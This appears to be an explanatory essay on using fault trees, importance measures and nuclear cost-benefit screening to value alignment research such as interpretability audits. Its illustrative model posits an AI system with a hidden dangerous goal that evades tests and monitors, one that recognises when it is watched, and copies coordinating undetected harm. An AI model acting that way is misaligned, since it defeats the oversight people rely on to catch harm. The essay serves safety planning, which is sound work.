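# Valuing alignment research that would add safeguards a risk model does not contain

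## Fault trees, event trees and importance measures

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating how likely a defined harm is. An analyst breaks the harm down into smaller failures, estimates a probability for each, and combines them using the rules of logic and probability. The analyst can then use the resulting risk model to estimate the probability of the overall harm and to rank the failures, so that funders can see where safety work would do the most good. Engineers developed these methods for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors, and several groups now apply them to advanced AI.

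Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It fits awkwardly into such rankings because much of it aims to create things that present systems lack, such as a dependable way to examine an AI's internal workings for dangerous goals before anyone uses it, or a kind of AI that pursues no goals of its own. Funders and AI companies still have to decide what that research is worth, but the risk models they might consult contain nothing that corresponds to it. The models are simple enough to build by hand, and seeing how they work helps explain why this gap is a problem and what anyone can do about it.

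Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation found that the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and getting them back was unacceptably low. Discouraged, NASA turned away from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986, according to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. The nuclear industry turned to it sooner. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

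### Working back from the harm, and forward from the trigger

A fault tree starts with a harm, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The analyst has to define the top event narrowly, since each tree covers only one. The engineers who analysed the Minuteman missile drew three separate trees, one for each kind of accident they feared, such as an accidental ignition of the motor. The analyst puts the immediate causes below the top event, then the causes of those, and so on until deciding to stop. The events at the bottom, called basic events, are failures or conditions that get a probability and are not broken down further. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) calls the stopping point the limit of resolution, and for a tree meant to produce a probability it advises stopping at failures for which data are obtainable.

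Two kinds of gate connect the levels. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. For two inputs A and B the probabilities are

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of B given that A has occurred. If the two are independent, the second formula reduces to a plain product.

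Once the tree is complete, an analyst can multiply out its logic into a list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but is no longer enough if any one event is removed. If a top event needs A together with either B or C, the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Even without probabilities, the list shows which single failures can cause the top event by themselves, because each is a cut set with one member. If a cut set consists of failures of identical parts, such as two valves from the same factory, one manufacturing defect could cause them all.

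An event tree runs the other way, forward in time. The NRC's *Event tree* page describes a tree that begins with an initiating event, something that challenges the plant, and branches on whether each system that could respond succeeds or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. Each of these systems is a safeguard, meaning anything that can stop a chain of events before the harm (engineers also say barrier). The probability at each branch is conditional on everything earlier along the path. The relevant figure for a second safeguard is therefore how often it fails in the cases that got past the first, which may be much higher than its average failure rate.

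In practice, analysts use event trees and fault trees together. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree supplies the probability for any branch too complicated to estimate directly.

### A small model of one AI deployment

The following model is invented and its numbers are illustrative. They come from no measurement of any real system, and their only job is to make the arithmetic visible. The top event is serious harm from one deployment of an AI system. There are five basic events:

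- **M**: the system has a dangerous hidden goal, one its developers did not intend and do not know about. Probability 0.10.
- **T**: behavioural tests before release, which look only at what the system does, miss that goal. Probability 0.5.
- **D**: monitoring during use misses the harmful act. Probability 0.2.
- **C**: the response comes too late. Probability 0.5.
- **E**: a harmful act arises from ordinary error, with no hidden goal behind it. Probability 0.01.

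Harm requires a harmful act, then a failure of monitoring (D), then a late response (C). The act can come from an ordinary error (E) or from a hidden goal (M) that the tests missed (T). In the fault tree, M and T feed an AND gate, the output of that gate and E feed an OR gate, and the OR gate's output feeds a final AND gate with D and C. The model assumes that a system whose hidden goal escapes the tests will attempt something harmful, and that an act caught by monitoring does no serious damage. A fuller model would replace each assumption with its own event.

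The event tree applies the same illustrative numbers to a thousand such deployments. In a hundred of them the system has a hidden goal, and tests miss it in fifty. Monitoring then misses the harmful act in ten of those fifty. Somebody notices by another route, but in five of the ten the response is too late to prevent harm. On the other path, ordinary error produces a harmful act in ten deployments. Monitoring misses two of these, and one of the two ends in harm. In total, six deployments in a thousand end in harm.

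The cut sets give the same answer. There are two of them:

$$M \cdot T \cdot D \cdot C = 0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.005$$

$$E \cdot D \cdot C = 0.01 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.001$$

and their sum is 0.006.

Adding the cut set probabilities is an approximation, because the sum counts twice the cases in which both cut sets occur. The OR formula above corrects for this by subtracting those cases once. Here, they are deployments in which a hidden goal gets past the tests, an ordinary error also occurs, and both monitoring and response fail. Their probability is 0.00005, so the exact risk is 0.00595 rather than 0.006. Fault-tree analysts call this the rare event approximation. It always overestimates the risk, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more accurate method once the cut sets add up to more than 0.1. In this example the error is under one per cent, far smaller than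 the uncertainty in the inputs.

A more serious weakness is that multiplying the probabilities treats the five events as independent, which they may well not be. A system clever enough to hide its goal from testers is presumably also better than average at acting unobserved, so D should be higher on the first path than on the second. At the extreme, if every hidden goal that fools the tests also fools the monitors, the first cut set rises from 0.005 to 0.025 and the total risk to 0.026, more than four times the base figure. Most current AI risk models assume independence, but Jackson and colleagues think the assumption is rarely justified. For example, they think a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. They explain that modellers keep assuming independence because they would otherwise have to estimate the correlation between every pair of parameters,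 and there are ten pairs with five parameters and forty-five with ten.

### Four ways to score an event

The total of 0.006 gives a manager no hint about what to do next. For that, analysts compute importance measures, which score each basic event by what it contributes to the total or by how the total responds to it. An early source is Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC that set out to evaluate how much a reactor's containment and its various safety functions mattered. Four measures are in common circulation. Write $R$ for the present risk, $R_i^{+}$ for the risk if event $i$ were certain, and $R_i^{-}$ for the risk if event $i$ could not happen. Then

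$$FV_i = \frac{\text{sum of the cut sets containing } i}{R}$$

$$RAW_i = \frac{R_i^{+}}{R} \qquad RRW_i = \frac{R}{R_i^{-}} \qquad B_i = R_i^{+} - R_i^{-}$$

These are Fussell-Vesely importance, risk achievement worth, risk reduction worth and the Birnbaum measure. With the example's illustrative probabilities, they have the following values.

| Event | Probability | FV | RAW | RRW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
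| M, hidden goal | 0.10 | 0.83 | 8.5 | 6 | 0.05 |
| T, tests miss it | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 6 | 0.01 |
| D, monitoring misses the act | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | undefined | 0.03 |
| C, response too late | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | undefined | 0.012 |
| E, ordinary error | 0.01 | 0.17 | 17.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

**Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of total risk from cut sets that contain a given event. M and T both score 0.005/0.006, or 0.83, because they appear only together. D and C score 1 because every route to harm in this model runs through both of them. The manager can see from these scores that five sixths of today's risk comes from hidden goals that the tests miss. The scores add up to 3.83 because each cut set counts once for every event in it, so a budget should not be divided in proportion to them.

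**Risk achievement worth** is the factor by which risk would grow if the event were certain. It is the natural measure for a proposal to drop a safeguard, and Rausand's *Component Importance* recommends it for estimating the significance of features removed from a system. Removing monitoring raises the illustrative risk from 0.006 to 0.03, a factor of 5. Removing the tests raises it only to 0.011, a factor of 1.83, because the tests already fail half the time and losing them can at most double the risk on the path they guard. This low factor does not indicate whether the tests are worth improving, but T's FV of 0.83 suggests that they are.

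Ordinary error has the highest RAW, 17.5, but adding cut sets becomes less accurate here. With E certain, the cut sets sum to 0.105, just over the 0.1 at which the handbook advises more care. The exact figure is 0.1, which gives a RAW of 16.8. Both RAW values support the same interpretation, that errors contribute little now because they are rare and the manager's job is to keep them rare.

**Risk reduction worth** (RRW) is the factor by which risk would shrink if the event could never happen, so it is the most that any improvement to that one item could achieve. Perfect tests would leave only the 0.001 from ordinary error, one sixth of the present risk. Eliminating error would leave 0.005, hence the 1.2. RRW carries the same information as FV. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014), a presentation from Finland's nuclear regulator, gives the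 relation as RRW = 1/(1 − FV). For D and C the formula divides by zero, because perfect monitoring would eliminate every chain of events in the example. This happens because the example has no path that avoids the monitors, so it should not be taken as a finding about monitoring.

Rausand also defines a credible improvement potential, which uses an achievable failure probability instead of zero. If better tests missed a quarter of hidden goals instead of half, the first cut set would fall to 0.0025 and the illustrative total to 0.0035. A manager deciding whether to pay for those tests would find that reduction of 0.0025 more useful than the maximum possible reduction of 0.005.

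**The Birnbaum measure** is the rate at which total risk changes as the event's probability changes. Raising E by 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.02, increases the risk by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, while raising T by the same amount increases it by only 0.0001. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, use the measure to decide which estimates deserve work. Analysts start with rough guesses for everything, compute Birnbaum, and then spend most of their effort finding good data for the events that score high. Haugen and Rausand also note that the score depends on the rest of the tree and ignores how probable the event itself is, so a nearly impossible event can score highest. In the example, E scores twice as high as M, yet doubling M's probability would add five times as much risk as doubling E's, because M starts out ten times as likely.

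The four rankings differ because each measure captures a different aspect of risk. E is last by FV and first by RAW and Birnbaum. Regulators have tended to rely on FV and RAW. In 2000 the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a letter from one of its advisory committees, listed those two as commonly used and Birnbaum as occasionally used. Together, FV and RAW cover most of what a manager wants to know, namely which events contribute most to the risk now and which would increase it most if they occurred. Comparing published scores requires checking their definitions first, because some authors subtract one from RAW and RRW and others report differences instead of ratios.

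All four formulas apply only to an event $i$ that is already in the tree, so they give no score to a safeguard missing from it.

### Risk models for AI in 2026

Quantitative models of this sort are new to AI, and few groups build them. But the European Union's Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models calls for systemic risk modelling by "state of the art" methods, without defining them. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with twenty-two experts, find no consensus on which methods qualify.

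One leading proposal is a six-step procedure set out in 2025 by Malcolm Murray of the research organisation SaferAI and his colleagues. The modeller picks representative scenarios, splits each into how often attempts begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows, and sets a baseline from historical data. Experts then estimate how far AI assistance shifts each number, using benchmark scores as clues. The output is a range for expected damage per year. A companion paper by Barrett and colleagues applied the procedure to AI-assisted cyberattacks, breaking attacks into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The other leading proposal, from Krystal Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. It is meant to estimate whether an AI-enabled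 cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response such as a pause in deployment.

Both proposals have been developed mainly for cyberattacks, where a human attacker starts the chain of events and the AI is a tool. The wider field also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Loss of control, in which the AI system itself evades safeguards or pursues aims nobody gave it, has received much less attention, and Jackson and colleagues include only subsets of it. Modellers have no counterpart to MITRE ATT&CK that would give them an agreed list of steps to put in a tree, and no historical analogues from which to map the ways loss of control could happen. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they add up only the few scenarios someone has chosen to model. A lower bound can still help compare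 interventions, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

The example model, with its hidden goal M, falls in this thinly covered area. So does part of a third effort, broader than the other two, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, all at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They doubt that the classical fault tree can simply be carried over to AI. An analyst can divide an electricity grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates and combine those rates mathematically, but cannot do the same with a neural network. Its decision rules are opaque and change with each round of further training, and a capable system may find ways to fail that nobody included in a diagram.

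Their framework keeps the rigor of risk assessment but changes most of its methods. It begins with aspect-oriented hazard analysis, in which assessors work through a taxonomy instead of a list of familiar scenarios. The taxonomy covers the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its surroundings let it do) and the areas of society it could affect. For each entry, assessors ask what harm could come from the system's competence and what from its incompetence. Next they trace pathways forward from the system to society and backward from a harm to whatever in the system would enable it. Finally they assign each risk a likelihood and a severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind them. A workbook tool gathers the results into a report card.

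The likelihoods in that last step are bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, because the framework's designers regard precise probabilities as out of reach for events without precedent. How much this imprecision matters depends on the measure. For engineered systems, Stamatelatos and colleagues find that importance scores tend to fall into clusters that are orders of magnitude apart, so poor data usually doesn't change the ranking. In the example, however, the ranking can reverse within a single band. Suppose M lies anywhere between 0.01 and 0.10 and the other illustrative numbers stay the same. At the top of the band, hidden goals account for 83 per cent of the risk and ordinary error for 17 per cent. At the bottom, the first cut set falls to 0.0005, and hidden goals account for 33 per cent and error for 67 per cent. This reversal changes whether a manager should spend first on finding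 hidden goals or on preventing mistakes.

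## Why a safeguard missing from the model gets no score

Suppose a research group asks the manager in the example to fund an interpretability audit, which would examine the system's internal workings to look for a dangerous goal before release. The table of importance scores has rows for M, T, D, C and E, but none for an audit. A missing row is not the same as a low score, and adding the row helps less than one might expect.

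### From the model's logic to a missing row

Anyone who computes an importance measure needs two inputs, the logic of the risk model and the probabilities of its basic events. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, call the logic the structure function, meaning the expression that fixes whether the top event occurs, given which basic events occur. For the example it is

$$\text{harm} = \big((M \text{ and } T) \text{ or } E\big) \text{ and } D \text{ and } C$$

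Expanding this expression gives the two minimal cut sets, and the calculation uses no other information about the deployment except the probabilities. According to Karanta's survey for the Finnish research centre VTT, *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, the cut sets contain all the relevant information about a system's reliability with respect to a given top event. Two analysts who start from the same cut sets and probabilities therefore get the same scores, even if one of them works near a laboratory that is a month away from a working audit.

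The tree describes how this deployment could go wrong as it stands, so it leaves out safeguards that nobody has built. If there is no audit for hidden goals, the tree has no event for the audit failing to catch one. All four formulas need an event $i$, so the audit's score is undefined.

That is different from zero, because zero is a result. Suppose the analyst had added an event P, "the developer's documentation is out of date", and had written the hidden-goal route as "M and T, or M and T and P". The second alternative is redundant, since M and T are enough by themselves, so P drops out of the minimal cut sets. Its FV and Birnbaum scores are 0, and its RAW and RRW are 1, the lowest they can be. Somebody has looked at the documentation and found that, on this model's logic, it has no effect on the risk. Nobody has looked at the audit. In a spreadsheet sorted by score the two are easy to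 confuse, since neither gets any money. (The missing score is no evidence in favour of the audit either. Every bad idea that nobody has built is missing from the table too.)

A table of a system's existing parts can leave out the most effective improvement, as an example from Laitonen and Niemelä shows. Their system is a single water line made of a pipe, a valve and a pump, and any one failure stops the flow. The total failure probability is 0.0101, nearly all of it from the pump. A pump that never failed would cut the total by a factor of about 92, far more than any other improvement to an existing part. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel with the first pair lowers the failure probability to 0.0000211, a factor of 479. This factor is about five times the one for a perfect pump because the addition backs up the valve as well as the pump. The original table could not have included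 this figure because it covers only existing parts.

### Four things a research project might deliver

Alignment research can alter a risk model in four ways, and the scores as they stand fully cover only one of them.

The easy case is research that gives a better value to an event already in the tree. Better behavioural tests would lower T. A measurement project might also change T without improving any test, if researchers planted known hidden goals in practice systems and counted how many the tests missed. If the answer were 0.8 instead of the illustrative 0.5, the computed risk would rise from 0.006 to 0.009, although no system had become more dangerous. All four measures apply to T, but they measure how far the risk would move, not whether the move would change anyone's decision. Suppose the manager refuses to release any system with a risk above 0.008 (again an invented figure). Learning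 that T is 0.8 would stop the release, but learning that T is 0.6 would not, since the total would then be 0.007. T's scores are the same whatever the limit. To fill this gap, Borgonovo and Cillo propose an extra measure, the decision worth, which combines RAW and RRW with the limit.

An interpretability audit would add a safeguard somewhere in a chain of events that the risk model already contains, in which an AI has a hidden goal, testing misses it, and the AI then acts on it undetected.

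Non-agentic AI, meaning AI built to answer, predict or explain without pursuing its own goals, would remove or replace events in the risk model. If such a design worked, M and T would no longer describe anything in the system. Other events would probably replace them, such as a person acting on a confident but wrong prediction. M's RRW of 6 accounts for removing M but not for adding these new events.

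Finally, some research defends against a chain of events that nobody has modelled. Several copies of a system might, for instance, each act in ways that look harmless to the monitors but together cause serious damage. The example has no cut set for this, so its figure of 0.006 leaves out the harm, and a method for detecting such coordination would not lower that figure.

These cases differ in how much work an analyst must do before scoring them. The analyst only has to add one event to an existing tree for the audit, but has to redraw the tree for a non-agentic design. With the coordinated copies, someone first has to notice the danger.

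### Entering the audit as certain to fail

An engineer might answer that, for the audit at least, the missing row is a matter of bookkeeping. Put in an event A, "the audit misses the hidden goal", directly after T, and give it a probability of 1, since an audit that nobody performs is sure to miss. With the illustrative numbers, the hidden-goal cut set becomes

$$M \cdot T \cdot A \cdot D \cdot C = 0.10 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.005$$

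The total is still 0.006, every other event keeps its old score, and the audit now has its own scores. The table shows them next to those of the behavioural tests.

| Measure | A, audit misses (probability 1) | T, tests miss (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| FV | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RAW | 1 | 1.83 |
| RRW | 6 | 6 |
| Birnbaum | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The two importance measures that regulators use most give conflicting results for the absent audit. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is the same as that of the tests, but its risk achievement worth is 1, the lowest possible value, which means the audit does not matter by that measure.

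The cause is a relation that Laitonen and Niemelä derive between the two. For an event with probability $X$,

$$RAW \approx 1 + FV\left(\frac{1}{X} - 1\right)$$

When $X$ is 1 the bracket is zero, so RAW is 1 whatever the FV. RAW compares the present risk with the risk if the safeguard were gone, and this safeguard is already absent. FV measures how much of the present risk passes through the place where the safeguard would stand. FV and its companion RRW are the relevant measures for deciding whether to build a safeguard, and RAW becomes useful once it is built. In the water-line example, the new pump has a RAW of 479, the same factor by which the second line reduced the risk, because the risk would return to its original level if the new pump were certain to fail.

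The trick gives the audit an FV of 0.83, the share of modelled risk that a perfect audit in that position could stop. This result is weaker than it looks because the FV of an event entered this way depends only on its position. A worthless check placed after the tests would also have an FV of 0.83, and so would each of ten rival audit methods, nine of which might be useless. The analyst has to judge where the event belongs, too. If the research group claimed that its audit could also spot systems prone to ordinary error, the analyst would place A above the OR gate, where it covers both routes to harm, and its FV would be 1.

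The arithmetic also depends on how the analyst treats an event that is certain. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, follows earlier writers in warning that giving an event a probability of 1 is only a shortcut. The proper method is to declare the event true and solve the model's logic again. For the audit, "M and T and true and D and C" then simplifies to "M and T and D and C". A no longer appears in the minimal cut sets, so its FV drops from 0.83 to 0. The audit gets a useful score only if the analyst keeps A in the tree as an uncertain event, even though it is known to be true.

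Engineers use this device on real plants. In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, Blanchard and Youngblood ranked the electrical equipment inside a reactor's containment building by how much it needs a programme to ensure that it survives the heat and steam of an accident. They sorted the vulnerable components into about fifty groups, paired the groups with five kinds of accident conditions, and added the resulting 250 or so events to the plant's fault trees, each with a failure probability of 1. This produced tens of thousands of new cut sets. They note that RAW played no role in the ranking. Thirteen groups met the customary FV cut-off of half a per cent.

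Blanchard and Youngblood then checked the choice by treating those thirteen groups as protected and all the others as certain to fail. The computed frequency of core damage was several times higher than in the plant's original model. Protecting everything that ranked high was not enough, and they suggest that the cut-off may have to be lower. Anyone who funds safeguards from the top of an FV list down to some cut-off could have the same problem.

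The staff of their plant could also supply a list of equipment with the location of every item, so the analysts knew which events to add. Alignment researchers have no such list. A is easy to add because interpretability audits are a familiar idea, but an analyst cannot assign a probability of 1 to a safeguard that no one has yet conceived. The NRC's *Formal Methods of Decision Analysis Applied to Prioritization of Research*, a 2003 report on ranking research for advanced reactors, acknowledges a similar limit in research planning. Youngblood and his co-writers point out that anyone choosing from a fixed list can do no better than the best item on it. They add that many projects arguably help beyond present decisions, for instance by turning up better options later.

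### Measures meant for design features and spares

Engineers have wanted to score design changes since the early days of importance measures. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) presented their measures as a way to quantify the worth of design features and human actions, and to guide backfitting, the modification of plants already built. Vesely and colleagues had earlier proposed using risk reduction worth to choose improvements and risk achievement worth to guide maintenance and reliability assurance. When Vesely and Davis applied their measures to existing plant assessments, they found that the features most important for reducing risk were not necessarily the most important for keeping it under control.

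Their approach can show a manager where in the plant a backfit could reduce risk the most, which in the example is the hidden-goal route and monitoring. But it scores features through the failures already in an assessment, so it cannot distinguish between two backfits aimed at the same weak point, or score one that adds a safeguard the assessment does not contain.

The improvement potential, the fall in risk if a basic event could never occur, also covers only events already in the model. Haugen and Rausand show that it equals the event's Birnbaum score multiplied by its probability. With Rausand's credible version, an analyst could include the audit by widening T to mean "every check before release misses the goal" and estimating how much the audit would lower T's probability. This works only if the audit protects the same point as the tests, and somebody still has to supply the estimate.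 It doesn't work for a design that adds new events, because the calculation changes one probability and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

Redundancy importance does concern additions. In *Redundancy importance and allocation of spares in coherent systems*, Boland, El-Neweihi and Proschan (1992) study where in a system an engineer should install one or more spare components. The answer is related to the Birnbaum importance of the component being backed up, and *The increase in reliability and mean time to failure of a system* (1989) expresses the gain from a redundant part as a function of that importance. If the spare works independently, the gain is the Birnbaum score multiplied by the fall in the component's failure probability.

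Suppose the manager in the example could duplicate one safeguard with an equally good, independent copy. A second monitor would lower D from 0.2 to 0.04 and reduce the risk by 0.03 × 0.16 = 0.0048. A second response team would lower C from 0.5 to 0.25 and reduce the risk by 0.003. A second set of tests would reduce it by 0.0025. On these illustrative figures, the second monitor reduces the risk most by a wide margin, even though D does not have the highest Birnbaum score in the table and a monitor that already works fairly well may not look like the place to spend.

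The independence assumption carries a lot of that result. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, show why with a few lines of algebra. If two parts can each fail independently or through a shared cause $X$, then

$$(A_{ind} + X)(B_{ind} + X) = A_{ind}B_{ind} + X$$

where multiplication means "and" and addition means "or". The shared cause defeats both parts by itself. Let half of the monitor's misses come from something that would also fool the copy, such as the system recognising when its operators are watching. Both monitors then miss about 0.11 of harmful acts instead of 0.04, and the saving falls from 0.0048 to about 0.0027. Much of the actual work of risk analysis, according to Youngblood and colleagues, is a search for such links.

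Boland and colleagues also define their measure relative to an available set of spares, and an audit that research may or may not produce is not available. It can reasonably be placed in the model as a spare for the behavioural tests, but the measure cannot supply the audit's reliability. A change of design cannot be placed this way, because it is not a spare for anything.

Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, replaces individual scores with top event prevention analysis, which looks for a collection of elements that is necessary and sufficient for the protection wanted. In the example with A added, the analyst seeks the smallest sets of events whose prevention would break both cut sets. The five sets are D alone, C alone, and E paired with one of M, T or A. The method treats the absent audit the same way as the existing tests and assigns no probability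 to either. A perfect audit would prevent the harm if ordinary error were also eliminated, but not by itself, because the route through ordinary error would remain open.

For the reactor containment, Blanchard and Youngblood used a stricter criterion, under which an accident can damage the core only if at least two unlikely failures occur. The analysis produced more than 180,000 acceptable sets, and they picked one of those with the fewest accident-condition events. It covered seventeen equipment groups, compared with thirteen under the FV ranking, and kept the core damage frequency within ten per cent of the original. The comparison favours the method, though it concerns one plant and FV would have chosen more groups with a lower cut-off.

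Prevention analysis cannot choose among the sets by how achievable they are. It counts perfect monitoring and perfect auditing equally, even if one is close and the other decades away. It also leaves out whatever the tree leaves out. Without A in the model, the five sets become four and none includes an audit. Youngblood and colleagues call their set of scenarios "notionally" complete, partly because nobody can prove that a risk assessment is complete. They argue that engineers still do better with such an assessment than without one, provided that they supplement it with safety margins and several layers of defence.

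### Trouble with changes that touch several events

Even after an analyst has added a proposed design to the tree, summing single-event scores can mislead, because a new design rarely affects only one event. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and the importance of a group. Borgonovo works out which measures can be extended to groups. FV can, though the rule for combining it depends on the gates. M and T, which feed the same AND gate, have a joint FV of 0.83, the same as each has alone, while M and E have a joint FV of 1. The Birnbaum measure has no group version, because it is a rate of change with respect to one probability and a group has several.

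With the illustrative numbers, halving M alone, the chance of a hidden goal, lowers the risk by 0.0025, and halving D alone, the chance that monitoring misses an act, lowers it by 0.003. Adding these reductions gives 0.0055, but a design that halves both lowers the risk by only 0.00425, to 0.00175. The sum is too high because rarer hidden goals leave less risk for better monitoring to remove.

In its 2000 letter, the NRC's advisory committee added that importance scores depend on the scope of the assessment, and that incomplete modelling of fires, human performance, and periods of low power or shutdown distorts them. Even the scores of events that the analyst has modelled well are distorted. If the example omitted a chain that added another 0.004 to the total risk, the true share of risk from hidden goals would be 0.5 instead of 0.83, and the audit's FV would fall too.

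The committee also found the cut-offs arbitrary. In some applications a component counted as highly significant if its FV exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2, or if its FV exceeded 0.1, or if its RAW exceeded 100. Other applications used other numbers, and some plant operators gave RAW more weight than FV. It was unknown how these choices related to the frequency of core damage. Under the first rule, the absent audit would count as highly significant because of its FV alone, but an operator who looked mainly at RAW would drop it.

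Where feasible, the committee preferred to compute the core damage frequency under each option instead of using the scores. For the audit, that means giving A a probability below 1 and comparing the new total with 0.006.

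## Estimating the most a new safeguard could save

To compare the totals with and without the audit, an analyst needs the probability that the audit misses a hidden goal, which nobody can measure before the audit exists. But an analyst can calculate the total for an audit that never misses. This gives the largest fall in risk the audit could bring about, which engineers call a bounding estimate. If even a perfect audit would save less than it costs, the manager can reject the proposal without knowing how good the audit would be.

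Nuclear engineers routinely make such estimates for equipment that plants do not have. To extend an American plant's operating licence, its owner must consider severe accident mitigation alternatives, unless the NRC has already considered them for that plant. These are changes to equipment, procedures or training that could prevent serious damage to the reactor core or limit the release of radioactive material afterwards. Travers (2000), in *Denial of Petition (PRM 51-7) for Rulemaking*, traces the requirement to a 1989 ruling by a federal appeals court, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*. The NRC had argued that severe accidents were remote and speculative, but the court rejected this because the agency had put no basis for it on record. Ten years later the industry petitioned the NRC to drop the requirement from licence renewals. Travers, then the agency's executive director for operations,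 recommended denying the petition.

### How reactor owners estimate the benefit

The usual procedure comes from the *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis Guidance Document* (2005), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, wrote as a template for licence renewals.

The analyst first works out what the plant's accident risk costs. The plant's risk model gives the frequency of core damage, and further models estimate how much radioactive material would escape and what it would do to people and property within 50 miles. In the institute's worked example, accidents cause an average of 9 person-rem a year off site (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose, summed over everyone exposed). At $2,000 per person-rem, that is $18,000 a year. Over a twenty-year extension, with future costs discounted at 7 per cent a year, the total is 10.76 times as much,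 or $193,680. Economic losses off site add $225,960, radiation doses to plant workers add $381, and cleaning up the site and buying replacement power add $20,440, which brings the sum to $440,461.

That figure excludes fires and earthquakes because plants often have only rough analyses of them. If, according to a rough analysis, fire causes core damage about as often as everything else combined, the analyst doubles the figure. The result, $880,922, is the plant's maximum benefit. It is the value of eliminating all the risk, so no change to the plant can be worth more.

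The analyst then lists candidate safeguards. Some come from the risk model, where the analyst might look for a remedy for every failure with an RRW above 1.005, meaning that eliminating the failure would cut the core damage frequency by about half a per cent or more. Others come from earlier studies of the plant, analyses of similar plants, and standard lists that the institute compiled for the two main types of reactor. The standard lists include equipment that the plant's own model would not contain, such as an extra diesel generator or a buried power line. The industry has therefore solved the problem of the missing row for any safeguard that somebody at another plant has already proposed.

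The analyst then drops candidates that do not fit the plant's design, duplicate something it already has, or would improve a system with almost no effect on the risk. The analyst also drops candidates that obviously cost more than the maximum benefit. In the institute's sample list, this rules out the extra diesel generator, because an earlier applicant had estimated its cost at more than $20 million.

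For the remaining candidates, the analyst reruns the risk model as if the change were in place, using generous assumptions. A digital system that protects against large pipe breaks would not prevent all of them, but the institute's example removes every large pipe break from the model. Another example removes every battery failure and uses that single run to estimate the benefit of five candidates. The analyst converts the remaining risk to dollars and subtracts it from the maximum benefit to get the benefit of the change. In the sample results, one candidate replaces one of two identical valves with a different type, so that a single defect cannot disable both. It would save at most $520,440 and cost $424,783, so it passes. Using the fire-water system as a backup for the containment spray would save at most $178,000 and cost $1.5 million, so it fails.

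Finally, the analyst changes the assumptions to see whether any rejected candidate would now pass. Discounting at 3 per cent instead of 7 raises the multiplier from 10.76 to about 15, increasing the off-site part of the benefit by 40 per cent. Other runs change the evacuation speed or the number of years, or allow for uncertainty in the core damage frequency. The NRC estimates that the 95th percentile of that frequency is typically two to five times the mean, so a candidate that fails by a smaller factor is worth re-examining.

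NRC staff follow a similar rule. Under the NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, part of its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, analysts who screen a proposal should maximise its estimated benefits and minimise its estimated costs, so that they do not discard a worthwhile change. Because of this bias, failing the screen is stronger evidence than passing it. The Nuclear Energy Institute accordingly describes candidates that pass as only "potentially cost-beneficial".

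### What the reviews kept

Combustion Engineering's *Design Alternatives for the System 80+ Nuclear Power Plant* (1992) evaluated eleven additions to the company's new reactor design. It assumed that each addition worked perfectly, had perfect support systems and eliminated every accident sequence it addressed. It valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000.

| Addition | Reduction in risk if perfect | Greatest benefit | Estimated cost |
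|---|---|---|---|
| Containment spray | 90% | $27,600 | $1,500,000 |
| Filtered vent | 85% | $26,300 | $10,000,000 |
| Batteries and emergency feedwater | 69% | $21,100 | $2,000,000 |
| Cooling for the coolant pumps' seals | 16.5% | $6,034 | $100,000 |
| Auxiliary spray for the pressurizer | 6.7% | $2,050 | $5,000,000 |
| Relief valves for a failed shutdown | 4.2% | $1,290 | $1,000,000 |

The other five would each have reduced the risk by 2.5 per cent or less, and none of the eleven was worth its cost. Combustion Engineering explained that the design started with very little risk, since its core damage frequency was about a hundredth that of existing plants. If a 90 per cent reduction is worth $27,600, eliminating all the risk would be worth about $31,000. The cheapest addition cost $100,000, so that comparison alone would have been enough to reject all eleven.

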